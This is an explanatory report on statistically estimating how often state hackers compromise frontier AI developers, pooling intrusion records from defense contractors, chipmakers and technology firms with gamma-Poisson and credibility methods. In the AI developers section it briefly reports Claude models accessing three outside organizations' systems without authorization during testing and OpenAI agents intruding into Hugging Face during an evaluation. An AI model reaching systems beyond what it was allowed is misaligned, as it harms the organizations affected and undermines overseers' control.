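# Estimating how often AI developers are hacked by pooling intrusion records from defense, semiconductor and technology firms

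## What is being estimated, and why is the AI developers' own record not enough?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Foreign intelligence services have reason to break into these companies, and anyone who insures, regulates or runs one would like to know how often to expect a break-in. But the companies are few and young, so their own record provides little data. One way to get more data is to add the records of defense contractors, chipmakers and large technology firms, which are older and also hold secrets of interest to foreign states. A hierarchical Bayesian model is a statistical model that can combine these groups. It gives each group its own intrusion rate, assumes that the rates come from a common distribution, and estimates the rates and the distribution together, so the estimate for a group with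 little data also draws on the other groups' data.

The aim is to estimate the chance that a state intruder will compromise a given frontier AI developer next year. OpenAI and Anthropic already treat the threat as real and have hired from US intelligence to counter state espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). According to a Financial Times investigation relayed in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), security assessments place both companies at or below Level 3 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. The scale rates how well a company protects its model weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do. Level 3 defenses may stop criminals but could fall short against skilled, government-backed hackers.

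A security level of this kind describes which attackers a company could hold off, but not how many times a year stronger attackers try or what share of attempts succeed. An insurer setting a premium, or a board deciding what to spend on security, needs to know how often the company is likely to be hacked.

### Definitions

A compromise is an intruder's confirmed unauthorized access to a firm's internal systems. By default the intruder is a state or a state-backed group.

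The wording of the definition determines whether some real intrusions are counted. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI. The team says it reached the company's internal code repository and then reported the flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). This was an intrusion in the ordinary sense, but the default definition excludes it because no state was behind it.

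An episode at Anthropic is harder to classify as a hack or not. In April 2026 the company confirmed that a few contractors at outside data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model, and used models outside their assigned work. Nobody took weights or breached the core networks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack essay, calls what appears to be the same episode a reported breach of Anthropic's systems. The essay also mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, which would count only if the hacker worked for a state.

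Compromise also covers more than model theft, since an intruder who only reads a firm's email has still compromised the firm. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

A firm-year is one firm observed for one year, so ten developers observed for two years give 20 firm-years. The compromise rate, written λ, is the expected number of compromises per firm-year.

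### From a rate to a probability

If compromises arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per firm-year, the number in one firm-year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is exp(−λ). The annual compromise probability, meaning the chance of at least one, is therefore 1 − exp(−λ). At λ = 0.10 this is 9.5%, slightly less than 10% because years with two or more compromises count only once.

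Cyber risk researchers use the same distribution, with reservations. *MAGIC* (2022), a method for assessing how likely an organization is to suffer cyber incidents, offers the Poisson formula as one option. The method separates organizations that carry on unchanged after an incident from those that detect it at once and take countermeasures. A firm that tightens its defenses after a first compromise does not have the constant rate that the formula assumes.

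The model also assumes that firms are hacked independently of one another. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) keeps this assumption for "idiosyncratic" incidents, whose causes are specific to one firm. For systematic incidents, which can affect many firms together (through a flaw in software they all use, for example), it uses a Cox process, a Poisson process whose rate is itself random. A state campaign against a whole industry would be a systematic incident. When many firms have bad years together, the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, and intervals computed from that distribution are too narrow. A common remedy is the negative binomial distribution, and *Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions* (2019) cites work on it. The plain Poisson model is still the sensible place to start, provided readers remember that its intervals understate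 the uncertainty.

### Prior and posterior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about λ before seeing the counts. Combining the prior with the counts gives the posterior, which describes what the analyst believes afterwards.

The convenient prior for Poisson counts is a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and has two settings, a and b, with mean a/b. *Exact and efficient inference for Partial Bayes problems* (2018) sets out a model of this form, in which each unit has its own rate and observation time, and the rates follow a gamma distribution. *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments* (2022) uses much the same model for workplace accidents. One can think of a as a number of imagined earlier compromises and b as the imagined firm-years in which they happened.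 After y real compromises in t real firm-years, the posterior is a gamma distribution with settings a + y and b + t.

An analyst who starts with a = 1 and b = 10, a mean rate of 0.10, and then sees one compromise in 20 firm-years gets a posterior with a = 2 and b = 30, a mean rate of 0.067. Because λ is uncertain, the annual probability of compromise is the average of 1 − exp(−λ) over the posterior, which is 1 − (30/31)², or 6.3%. Using the mean rate alone gives 6.4%. The middle 95% of the posterior runs from a rate of 0.008 to 0.19.

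This answer depends heavily on the prior because the record is short. With a still at 1, setting b to 50, for an analyst who expects a rate of 0.02, lowers the posterior mean to 0.029. Setting b to 2, for one who expects 0.5, raises it to 0.091. The two estimates differ by a factor of about three, though both use the same single compromise. If the record were instead 24 compromises in 200 firm-years, the estimates would be 0.10 and 0.12, close enough for most purposes. The case for using other firms' records is that they can replace the analyst's guess when the AI developers' own record is short.

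### What a clean record would prove

Suppose ten AI developers had each gone two years without a known compromise, for a total of 20 firm-years. If the rate is λ per firm per year, the chance of such a record is exp(−20λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 2.996/20, or about 0.15. A higher rate would make the record even less likely, so 0.15 is the 95% upper limit. The clean record is therefore compatible with a 14% chance that a given company is compromised in a given year.

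Medical statisticians call this calculation the rule of three, because the limit is about 3 divided by the amount of observation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts it to samples above 30, but that condition applies to the version for patients who either do or do not suffer a side effect. For a Poisson rate, 3/t is as accurate at 20 firm-years as at 2,000. A confidence level above 95% gives a higher limit, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out for trials with no adverse events. Here the 99% limit is a rate of 0.23 hacks per firm-year, or a 21% chance that a firm is hacked at least once in a year.

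The 14% is an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug regulators use the rule to assign frequency classes to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this may make some of them look more common than they are.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that anyone who reads a report of zero events ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. Both questions apply to AI developers. State intruders try to stay hidden, so some firm-years with no confirmed compromise may include compromises that nobody found. The ceiling of 0.15 covers only those that somebody would have confirmed.

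There are so few AI developers that one could watch nearly all of them, but even a complete census would show only how many compromises took place in those 20 firm-years. It would leave next year's rate as uncertain as before. *Missing data as data* argues similarly from near-complete coverage that if 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, there are probably very few, but that reasoning concerns only burglaries that have already happened.

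Waiting for more data is slow. Lowering the ceiling to 1% a year would take about 300 firm-years without a compromise. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. If we treat those 12 as the whole group, reaching 300 firm-years would take 25 years without a compromise at any of them, and by then both the firms and their attackers would be quite different.

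### An invented data set

The counts in the following table are invented and are used only to apply different methods to the same numbers. The last column shows the exact 95% confidence interval for each Poisson rate, converted to annual probabilities.

| Group (invented data) | Compromises | Firm-years | Rate per firm-year | Annual probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | 24 | 200 | 0.120 | 11.3% | 7.4% to 16.4% |
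| Chipmakers | 6 | 100 | 0.060 | 5.8% | 2.2% to 12.2% |
| Large technology firms | 15 | 100 | 0.150 | 13.9% | 8.1% to 21.9% |
| AI developers | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | 4.9% | 0.1% to 24.3% |
| All groups together | 46 | 420 | 0.110 | 10.4% | 7.7% to 13.6% |

Real numbers would be preferable, but the public counts do not follow one counting rule. One example is the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse database, a standard source in cyber risk research. *Identification and Estimation of Nonsymmetric Determinantal Point Processes* (2026) sorts the database's breaches into five sectors: finance and insurance, retail and other business, medicine, education, and government with nonprofits. None of the four groups in the table has its own sector. The breach types include lost devices, accidental disclosures and insider breaches as well as hacking, so the total can include lost laptops along with foreign intelligence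 operations.

Hackmageddon, a website that collects public reports of cyber incidents, sorts them by motive instead. *Generalized Poisson Difference Autoregressive Processes* (2020) uses its daily counts for crime, espionage and warfare. The espionage category is closer to what this report is estimating, but the paper's definition of an incident includes any observable event that jeopardizes a system's security, which is a much lower bar than confirmed access. If an analyst took one group's count from the first source and another's from the second, the difference could reflect the sources' counting rules as much as the firms themselves. Turning either count into a rate also requires knowing how many firms of each kind were observed and for how long.

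### No pooling and complete pooling

No pooling means estimating each group's rate from its own data alone. For the AI developers in the invented data, that gives 1/20, or 4.9% a year, with an interval so wide (0.1% to 24.3%) that it rules out very little. Disputes over borderline incidents, like the one about Anthropic's contractors, can also change the estimate a lot. If a criminal gang had carried out the one compromise, it would not count and the estimate would be zero. One more confirmed case would raise the estimate to 9.5%.

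Complete pooling gives every group one common rate. Adding up all the rows produces 46/420, or 10.4% a year, with a much narrower interval. But that interval is correct only if the four groups share a rate, and the invented rates for chipmakers and technology firms, 0.06 and 0.15, give some reason to doubt that they do. The AI developers contribute only 20 of the 420 firm-years, so the pooled figure is mostly an estimate for the other groups.

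If 12 developers each independently face the no-pooling rate, the chance that a state compromises at least one of them next year is 45%, compared with 73% at the pooled rate.

The statistics course notes *Hierarchical Models with Stan* say that separate analyses give noisy estimates for small groups, while a single model for all groups ignores real differences between them. *Hierarchical Bayes*, another set of notes, calls the two methods wrong in opposite directions.

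Partial pooling, the third method, estimates each group's rate as a compromise between the group's own data and the rates of the other groups, giving short records less weight. *Hierarchical Models* applies all three methods to the batting records of 18 baseball players, and the partially pooled estimates fall between the other two and closer to the overall average than the players' own figures. For the invented AI developers, the result should also lie between 4.9% and 10.4%. Where it lies in that range depends on how much the groups differ, and the main evidence for that is the rates of the three groups observed for longer (0.12, 0.06 and 0.15).

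## What do the public records show for each group of firms?

Defense contractors have the best public records of both compromises and firm-years. Even so, estimates of their rate range from about 0.001 to more than 2 compromises per firm-year, depending on which firms and events one counts. For chipmakers, large technology firms and AI developers, the public record is mostly a list of individual incidents, with no count of firm-years from which to calculate a rate.

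### The Transportation Command inquiry

US Transportation Command relies on private companies to carry most of the American troops and equipment it moves. In April 2013, the US Senate Armed Services Committee began investigating how much the command knew about successful intrusions into these companies' networks. The committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, approved in March 2014, describes about 50 successful intrusions or other cyber events between June 2012 and May 2013. At least 20 were successful intrusions by an "advanced persistent threat" (skilled intruders who often work for a government), and the command knew about two of these intrusions.

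According to the FBI, the skill, resources and interests of advanced persistent threats suggest government support, but investigators often cannot tie them to a particular country. The Defense Department had no single definition of the term, and the command's own definition did not mention governments. The term therefore does not always mean a state-backed group, but the difference matters little here because the committee concluded that all 20 intrusions came from actors associated with the Chinese government. The intrusions fit the default definition of a compromise well.

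The figure of 20 is the sum of two counts that cover different firms and different lengths of time. For the first count, the committee asked 11 contractors about intrusions in roughly the first five months of 2013. Six were airlines, three were shipping companies and two supplied computer services for logistics. Eight of the 11 knew of no intrusion. The other three listed 32 intrusions, and the FBI or the Defense Department linked 11 of these to advanced persistent threats.

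For the second count, the Senate Armed Services Committee gave the FBI a list of 79 contractors and asked which of them the bureau had notified of an intrusion between June 2012 and May 2013. The FBI had notified 16 companies about 20 events. It linked 15 of these to advanced persistent threats, and nine of those were successful intrusions. The committee's press release, *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, describes these nine as additional to the 11 from the survey, for a total of 20 across the two counts.

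The 20 intrusions come from two sources, which need separate rates. Eleven come from the survey of 11 contractors, which covered about five months, or 4.6 firm-years. That implies a rate of about 2.4 intrusions per firm-year. (One of the 32 intrusions happened in August 2013, after the survey period. If it was one of these 11, the rate is 2.2.) The other nine come from the FBI's list of 79 companies. Over 79 firm-years, they imply a rate of 0.11, or an annual probability of 10.8%. Dividing all 20 intrusions by the 11 surveyed contractors would give 1.8 per firm-year, but that combines the two sources and treats five months as a year.

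These two rates differ by a factor of about 20, although both come from the same inquiry into the same kind of contractor. A third set of records from the inquiry covers nine of the 79 companies, which belonged to a voluntary program for reporting intrusions to the Defense Cyber Crime Center, a Pentagon office. Seven of the nine reported a total of 146 incidents in the year, a category that includes failed attempts and unexplained anomalies. Only ten were successful intrusions into a network that held Defense Department information. The center judged eight to be probable advanced persistent threats and suspected the same of the other two.

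The following table shows the rates that an analyst could calculate from the inquiry.

| Records used | Events | Firms | Period | Rate per firm-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Crime Center, all incidents | 146 | 9 | 12 months | 16 |
| Committee survey, state-linked intrusions | 11 | 11 | 5 months | 2.4 |
| Cyber Crime Center, successful intrusions | 10 | 9 | 12 months | 1.1 |
| FBI, successful state-linked intrusions | 9 | 79 | 12 months | 0.11 |
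| Transportation Command's knowledge of the FBI's nine | 1 | 79 | 12 months | 0.013 |

The first and third rows cover the same companies in the same year, and their rates differ by a factor of 15 only because the first row includes attempts. The last two rows cover the same firms and the same type of event, but their rates differ because the FBI told the command almost nothing.

### How far to trust the FBI's count

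Of the five rates, the FBI's is the most useful for a model. The committee listed the companies before asking about intrusions, so the 63 companies without a notification stayed in the denominator. The FBI also separated successful intrusions from failed ones, and advanced persistent threats from other attackers. Its rate is close to the invented defense rate of 0.12 only by coincidence.

Nine events in 79 firm-years give an exact 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.22 per firm-year. The interval allows for chance but not for intrusions the FBI never heard about, and other agencies' records suggest there may have been some. The Cyber Crime Center knew of ten successful intrusions at six companies, all of them among the 16 the FBI had notified, but could not tell whether these were the same intrusions the FBI knew about. The Defense Security Service, which oversees contractors with access to classified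 information, knew of seven state-linked intrusions and could not match them to the FBI's either.

The 79 companies had 10 known state-linked intrusions that year if the three agencies' records overlap as much as possible, and 26 if they do not overlap at all. The rate could be between 0.13 and 0.33 intrusions per company, not counting intrusions that no agency knew about. The committee wrote that it could not determine the total known across the government.

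The survey's rate may be so much higher partly because the committee asked the companies directly, and a company knows about intrusions that never reach the FBI. Another possible explanation is the tiny sample, in which the intrusions were concentrated in a few firms. If all 11 contractors had faced the same rate, 11 intrusions would typically have left about four of them with none, but eight reported none. The committee pointed out that some of those eight may have had intruders without knowing it.

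The kind of company may matter too. Both computer-services suppliers in the survey reported intrusions, but only one of the nine airlines and shipping companies did. One of the suppliers accounted for 24 of the 32 intrusions of all kinds. Intruders may prefer such suppliers, or the suppliers may be better at noticing intruders. The survey data cannot distinguish these explanations, and with 11 firms the pattern could also be partly luck.

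The command was unaware of intrusions for more ordinary reasons. More than 80 companies had contracts with a clause that required them to report certain intrusions, but the command received two reports under it from October 2010 to August 2013. Both came from companies that believed they did not have to report. The clause applied only to systems that held or carried Defense Department information, and one contractor thought it covered only a single network run by a subcontractor. The supplier with 24 intrusions reported none to the command because the clause was an option in its contract that the command had never exercised.

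Contractors also had trouble telling who had attacked them. One company could not say whether four intrusions came from an advanced persistent threat, but the Defense Department later concluded that they did. A count based on the victims' judgment would have left out those four.

The inquiry is also limited as evidence about defense contractors in general because its firms moved people and cargo or supplied computer services. The committee chose them because the military would depend on them in a war. Companies that design weapons hold different secrets. The committee cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese military hackers had penetrated deep into the US operations of QinetiQ, which works on drones and military robots, but one case is not enough to estimate a rate for weapons makers. The data are also from 2012 and 2013, and both attackers and defenses have changed since then.

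### Reports from the whole defense industry

A much larger set of records gives a far lower rate. Since 2015, the Defense Department has required contractors to report within three days any cyber incident that affects certain sensitive defense information, the systems that hold it, or the contractor's ability to provide critical support. *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), by the US congressional audit agency GAO, counts over 1,500 of these mandatory reports from September 2015 through 2021. Companies also submitted 4,371 voluntary reports about activity that did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

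According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the Defense Department relies on about 200,000 private companies. If that number held throughout the six and a third years of reporting, there were about 1.27 million company-years and roughly 0.0012 reports per company-year. This rate is about a hundredth of the rate from the FBI's list.

From a random sample of the mandatory reports, GAO estimated that 36% described a successful compromise and 9% a failed attempt. In the remaining 55%, the contractor had entered the outcome as unknown. Each estimate has a margin of error of up to eight percentage points. The rate of successful compromises ranges from 0.0004 per company-year if none of the unknown cases was a success to 0.0011 if all of them were.

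If the unknown cases succeeded as often as the known ones, about 80% of the time, the rate would be just under 0.001. But contractors may find it easiest to establish the outcome when the damage is obvious, so 80% could be too high for the unknown cases.

None of these figures measures how often state hackers compromise firms. GAO's breakdown covers the outcome of each incident and the information and programs affected, but not who the attackers were. A break-in to a contractor's system by criminals seeking money would count toward the same total as one by a foreign intelligence service.

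The denominator is an even bigger problem. The 200,000 companies supply everything from weapon systems to maintenance, but only contractors that handle the protected information or provide critical support have to report, so many of the companies may never have had anything to report. The Senate committee put the number of companies with clearance for classified work at about 10,000. If all of the mandatory reports had come from those companies, the rate would be 0.024 reports per company-year, or 20 times as high. This estimate is no better, because clearance doesn't determine who has to report, but it shows how much the rate depends on the choice of denominator.

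Some incidents are also missing. The networks of some contractors connect directly to the Defense Department's, and the department's cybersecurity teams handle incidents on those connections. Officials at the Cyber Crime Center told GAO that they received no information from those teams about incidents affecting contractors.

The rates of 0.11 and 0.0012 can both be right because they measure different things. The FBI's figure counts successful state-linked intrusions at 79 companies of known military importance, including intrusions that the FBI discovered itself. The lower figure divides the reports that companies filed themselves by the size of an entire industry, in which most firms are probably of little interest to a foreign intelligence service. Frontier AI developers are more like the 79 companies in that they are few and hold valuable secrets, but their defenses may not be similar.

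GAO's 2022 report also counts more than 12,000 cyber incidents from 2015 to 2021, but these happened on the Defense Department's own networks, so they do not belong in a rate for contractors.

### Chipmakers

Security companies and journalists disclosed most of the publicly known intrusions at chipmakers. In August 2020 the Taiwanese security company CyCraft described a campaign that had compromised at least seven chip firms in Taiwan over about two years. The intruders sought chip designs and source code, and CyCraft linked them to China. It did not name the firms, so outsiders cannot check whether a later report about a Taiwanese chipmaker describes one of these intrusions.

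The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in November 2023 that a Chinese hacking group had access to the network of NXP, a large Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 to early 2020. Investigators discovered the intrusion while examining the same group's hack of Transavia, a Dutch airline, and it might otherwise still be unknown.

Intrusions this long are awkward to count. NXP had one compromise, but intruders were in its network during parts of four calendar years. Counting new compromises gives one event, in 2017, while counting the years in which the firm had an intruder gives four. The compromise rate λ is about new compromises, so the first method is right here, but it requires knowing when the intruder got in. Investigators often know only when they found the intruder. In a similar case from the Senate inquiry, the Chinese military compromised a contractor at some time between 2008 and 2010.

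More recent reports often describe attempted intrusions. The security company Proofpoint reported that China-aligned groups ran phishing campaigns against Taiwanese chip firms between March and June 2025. A phishing email counts as a compromise only if somebody confirms that it worked.

The thefts at Nvidia and Samsung in early 2022 were confirmed, but they do not count as state compromises because the group behind them, Lapsus$, was a criminal gang that stole data for extortion. They would belong in a count of successful intrusions by any attacker, which would probably be higher.

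### Large technology firms

The best-known early case is Operation Aurora. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers had stolen some of its intellectual property in an attack from China the month before, and had also targeted at least 20 other large companies. These 21 companies can't all be counted as hacked technology firms, because the other 20 included finance, media and chemical companies, and Google did not say that all of them had been compromised.

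Microsoft has disclosed several intrusions. In 2023 a Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of about two dozen of its customers, including US government agencies. Microsoft could not determine how the group got the key. In late November 2023, Russian state hackers got into Microsoft's corporate email by guessing the password of an old test account. The company detected them in January 2024 and announced in March that they had also reached some of its source code.

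The Russian intrusion is clearly a compromise. The Chinese one is harder to classify because the intruders read customers' mail on servers Microsoft operated, while the default definition refers to a firm's internal systems. The theft of the key would almost certainly qualify if its circumstances were known. Microsoft's count for 2023 is therefore one or two.

In October 2025 the network equipment company F5 disclosed that a state-backed intruder had had long-term access to its systems and had taken source code for its main product. F5 had discovered the intrusion in August. As with NXP, an analyst cannot tell from the discovery date which firm-year the compromise belongs to.

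One state operation can also compromise many organizations at once. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, whose software companies use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers received the update, but the White House later said that the hackers had compromised about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Many of the companies were technology firms. An analyst who counts every company that installed the update would get a far higher total than one who requires evidence that an intruder then used it. Under either rule, the intrusions violate the Poisson model's assumption that they are independent of one another.

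GAO mentions another case involving both groups, in which Chinese hackers breached five US defense and technology firms in November and December 2021. An analyst cannot divide the five compromises between the two groups without the firms' names. Even with the names it might be hard, because GAO counts companies that make laptops and semiconductors as part of the defense industry. The analyst has to assign each firm to one group before counting, or the same intrusion could enter the model twice.

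### AI developers

Few of the incidents that AI developers have disclosed meet the definition. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered an online forum for OpenAI employees in early 2023 and copied details about the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so the incident does not count as a state compromise. It would count if they were wrong, but the public could not easily find that out.

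The 2026 episode involving Anthropic's contractors has a similar problem. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. The contractors' access stayed open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody reached customer data.

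SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in April that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors. This may be the same episode or a second one. Neither account suggests that a state was involved, so the count of state compromises stays at zero either way. But an analyst counting all intrusions would have to decide whether to enter one or two, and with only about 20 firm-years, that choice could double the estimated rate.

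Anthropic's disclosures also show how an intruder could have avoided notice. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's filters for dangerous biological content did not run on traffic from about 50,000 people with access through its human feedback platforms. The same setting turned off both the filters and the logging of flagged messages. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. A state agent with such a job would have had authorized access, at least at first, so would not count as an intruder under a strict reading of the definition.

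The count of state compromises excludes two other kinds of incident that are sometimes described as hacks of or by AI companies. It excludes authorized security tests because the testers are trying to find and fix flaws, not collect intelligence for a government. It also excludes the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out during an evaluation, with no state behind them.

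The Hacktron team's entry into OpenAI does not count either. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes it as security testing, for which OpenAI paid a $6,500 bounty. The researchers reached the code through an employee's ChatGPT account, and a state group could have done the same before OpenAI fixed the flaws. The test therefore provides some information about defenses, but it does not show how often state intruders get in.

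Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an error in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* adds that two of the affected organizations told Anthropic they had not previously detected the activity, so an incident count based on their own monitoring would have missed both intrusions. Three incidents are far too few to estimate a detection rate, and no one has said that the victims were frontier AI developers.

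The most serious kind of compromise would be the theft of model weights. The *International AI Safety Report* identified no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, and none of the 2026 accounts described here reports one. Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October for a share offering. If the offering goes ahead, public information about the company may improve, because listed companies in the United States must disclose material cybersecurity incidents.

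### Why a list of cases is not a rate

The intrusion rate implied by CyCraft's seven compromised chip firms depends on how many firms in Taiwan the intruders could have chosen. The campaign lasted about two years. If 35 firms were comparable targets, there were 70 firm-years and the rate is 0.10 per firm-year. If 350 firms were, the rate is 0.01, and the seven cases are compatible with either.

Using only the firms that appear in news reports makes the estimate worse, since every one of them has been hacked. The choice of start date can cause the same error on a smaller scale. If an analyst starts Google's record in December 2009 because of Operation Aurora, the data is guaranteed to include at least one compromise. The denominator should also include the earlier years, in which Google announced nothing comparable.

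Lists compiled by following one attacker have no natural denominator either. The Senate committee notes that in 2013 the security company Mandiant reported that a single Chinese military unit had stolen data from at least 141 organizations. That count reflects how active the unit was, but not what share of potential victims it compromised or how many intrusions other units carried out at the same companies.

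The solution is to choose the firms and the years before looking at the incidents, as the committee did with its 79 contractors. For AI developers, one possible list is the 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report* counted for 2025. Following them from 2023 to 2025 gives slightly fewer than 36 firm-years, because xAI was founded during 2023. The list includes Microsoft, and the estimate depends heavily on whether Microsoft counts as an AI developer or a technology firm.

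Assuming the other 11 companies had no confirmed state compromise in those years, counting Microsoft as an AI developer gives the group one or two compromises in 36 firm-years, a rate of 0.028 or 0.056 per firm-year. If Microsoft is counted as a technology firm instead, the AI developers have none in 33 firm-years, and the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.09. The Russian hackers were in Microsoft's corporate email, not in a laboratory that trains AI models, which is a reason to count it as a technology firm. But a company that trains its models on the same network as the rest of its business would be exposed to the same intruders.

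These figures are only a rough check because they depend on the assumption about the other 11 companies. Before using the figures in a model, an analyst would need to search each company's disclosures year by year. To do the same for chipmakers and technology firms, the analyst would start with a list of companies chosen for their size or products, whether or not they have reported a hack.

The table below gives the best available counts for each group. The figures for AI developers rest on the same assumption.

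| Group and record | Events | Firm-years | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors, FBI list | 9 successful state-linked intrusions | 79 | Transport and computer-services firms only, in 2012–2013 |
| Defense contractors, committee survey | 11 state-linked intrusions | About 4.6 | Eleven firms, with every intrusion at three of them |
| Defense contractors, mandatory reports | Over 1,500 reports, 36% known to be successful compromises | About 1.27 million | Attackers not identified, and many firms had no duty to report |
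| Chipmakers | At least 8 firms compromised (seven in Taiwan, and NXP) | Unknown | No list of comparable firms without a known intrusion |
| Large technology firms | Google in 2009, Microsoft once or twice in 2023, F5 by 2025, and victims of the SolarWinds operation | Unknown | Well-known cases only, some with no known start date |
| AI developers, without Microsoft | 0 | About 33 | Depends on what companies detect and disclose |
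| AI developers, with Microsoft | 1 or 2 | About 36 | All known compromises are at one company, which also belongs to another group |

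## How does partial pooling let a firm with almost no data borrow from others?

Partial pooling moves each group's estimated compromise rate toward the average across groups, and moves it further when the group's record is short. In the invented data, the AI developers' estimated rate rises from 0.05 to 0.078 per firm-year, because one compromise in 20 firm-years is weak evidence that they are safer than other firms.

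This movement toward the average is called shrinkage. Statisticians also speak of borrowing information, a term that Ascolani, Franzolini and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric priors with full-range borrowing of information*, credit to John Tukey. Borrowing is justified because related groups probably have similar rates, so data on one group is also weak evidence about the others.

### The gamma-Poisson calculation

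The calculation starts with a gamma prior with settings a and b. At any rate λ, the prior density is proportional to λ^(a − 1) × exp(−bλ). For a group with that rate, the Poisson probability of y compromises in E firm-years is proportional to λ^y × exp(−Eλ). Under Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the product of the two:

λ^(a + y − 1) × exp(−(b + E)λ)

This is the gamma posterior described earlier, with settings a + y and b + E. Its mean is (a + y)/(b + E), which is also a weighted average:

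(a + y)/(b + E) = [E/(E + b)] × (y/E) + [b/(E + b)] × (a/b)

Here y/E is the group's own rate and a/b is the prior mean. The group's own rate gets a weight of E/(E + b), so the prior counts as much as b firm-years of data. If b is 18, the weight is 50% for a group with 18 firm-years and 91% for a group with 180.

The annual probability is again an average over all the possible rates. Multiplying the posterior by exp(−λ), the chance of a year without a compromise, has the same effect on its shape as adding one more clean firm-year, and the average chance of such a year works out to [(b + E)/(b + E + 1)]^(a + y). The chance of at least one compromise next year is therefore:

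1 − [(b + E)/(b + E + 1)]^(a + y)

For the invented data, we use a prior mean of 0.11, which is close to the overall rate of 46/420, and assume b is 18, so a is 1.98. The right value of b depends on how much the groups differ. The AI developers' own rate gets a weight of 20/38, or 53%. Their posterior mean is 2.98/38, or 0.078, and their annual probability of compromise is 1 − (38/39)^2.98, or 7.4%. The table shows the same calculation for all four groups.

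| Group (invented data) | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Partially pooled rate | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | 0.120 | 92% | 0.119 | 11.2% |
| Chipmakers | 0.060 | 85% | 0.068 | 6.5% |
| Large technology firms | 0.150 | 85% | 0.144 | 13.3% |
| AI developers | 0.050 | 53% | 0.078 | 7.4% |

The defense contractors' estimate hardly moves, because their 200 firm-years of data outweigh a prior equivalent to 18 firm-years. The AI developers' estimate moves the most and also becomes less uncertain. The middle 95% of their posterior runs from an annual probability of 1.6% to 17%, compared with 0.1% to 24.3% from their own data alone. The narrower interval is right only if the prior is right, because the calculation treats the prior's values of 0.11 and 18 as known.

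Partial pooling also makes the estimate depend less on how an analyst classifies a borderline incident. The AI developers' estimated annual probability of compromise is 5.0% if the analyst counts no compromises, 7.4% with one and 9.8% with two. Without pooling, the estimate with no compromises is zero.

The overall rate of 46/420 includes the AI developers, so the calculation counts their data twice. Leaving them out of that rate gives a prior mean of 0.1125 and a posterior mean of 0.080, so the double counting matters little here. It would matter more if the AI developers had supplied a larger share of the data.

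### Credibility theory

Insurance actuaries have used the same weighted average for about a century. According to *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, from the online actuarial textbook OpenActTexts, an insurer can estimate a customer's expected claims as Z times the customer's own average plus (1 − Z) times the average for similar customers. Actuaries call Z the credibility of the customer's record. They also apply the formula to whole classes of customers, which is closer to estimating rates for the four groups of firms.

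In the version named after the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann, Z is n/(n + K), where n is the number of observations. K is the average variance of a single observation around a customer's true mean, divided by the variance of the true means across customers. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the average variance of one firm-year's count in the invented data is 0.11. The gamma prior's variance is a/b², or 0.0061. Dividing 0.11 by 0.0061 gives 18, so K equals b.

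The value of b also equals the average rate divided by the variance of the groups' true rates. When the groups are very alike, that variance is small, so b is large and even a long record gets little weight. When the groups differ a lot, b is small and each group's estimate stays close to its own observed rate.

American actuaries proposed the credibility formula in the 1920s on heuristic grounds, according to Jewell's *Credible Means Are Exact Bayesian for Exponential Families*. Arthur Bailey and Allen Mayerson later showed that it gives the exact Bayesian answer in several cases, including Poisson counts with a gamma prior. Bühlmann showed that for other distributions it is still the best estimate that is linear in the data. Ohlsson and Johansson's *Exact Credibility and Tweedie Models* extended the exact result to customers with known differences in risk, again including the Poisson case.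 An insurer could therefore start from different expected rates for a large and a small AI developer and still use the same kind of formula.

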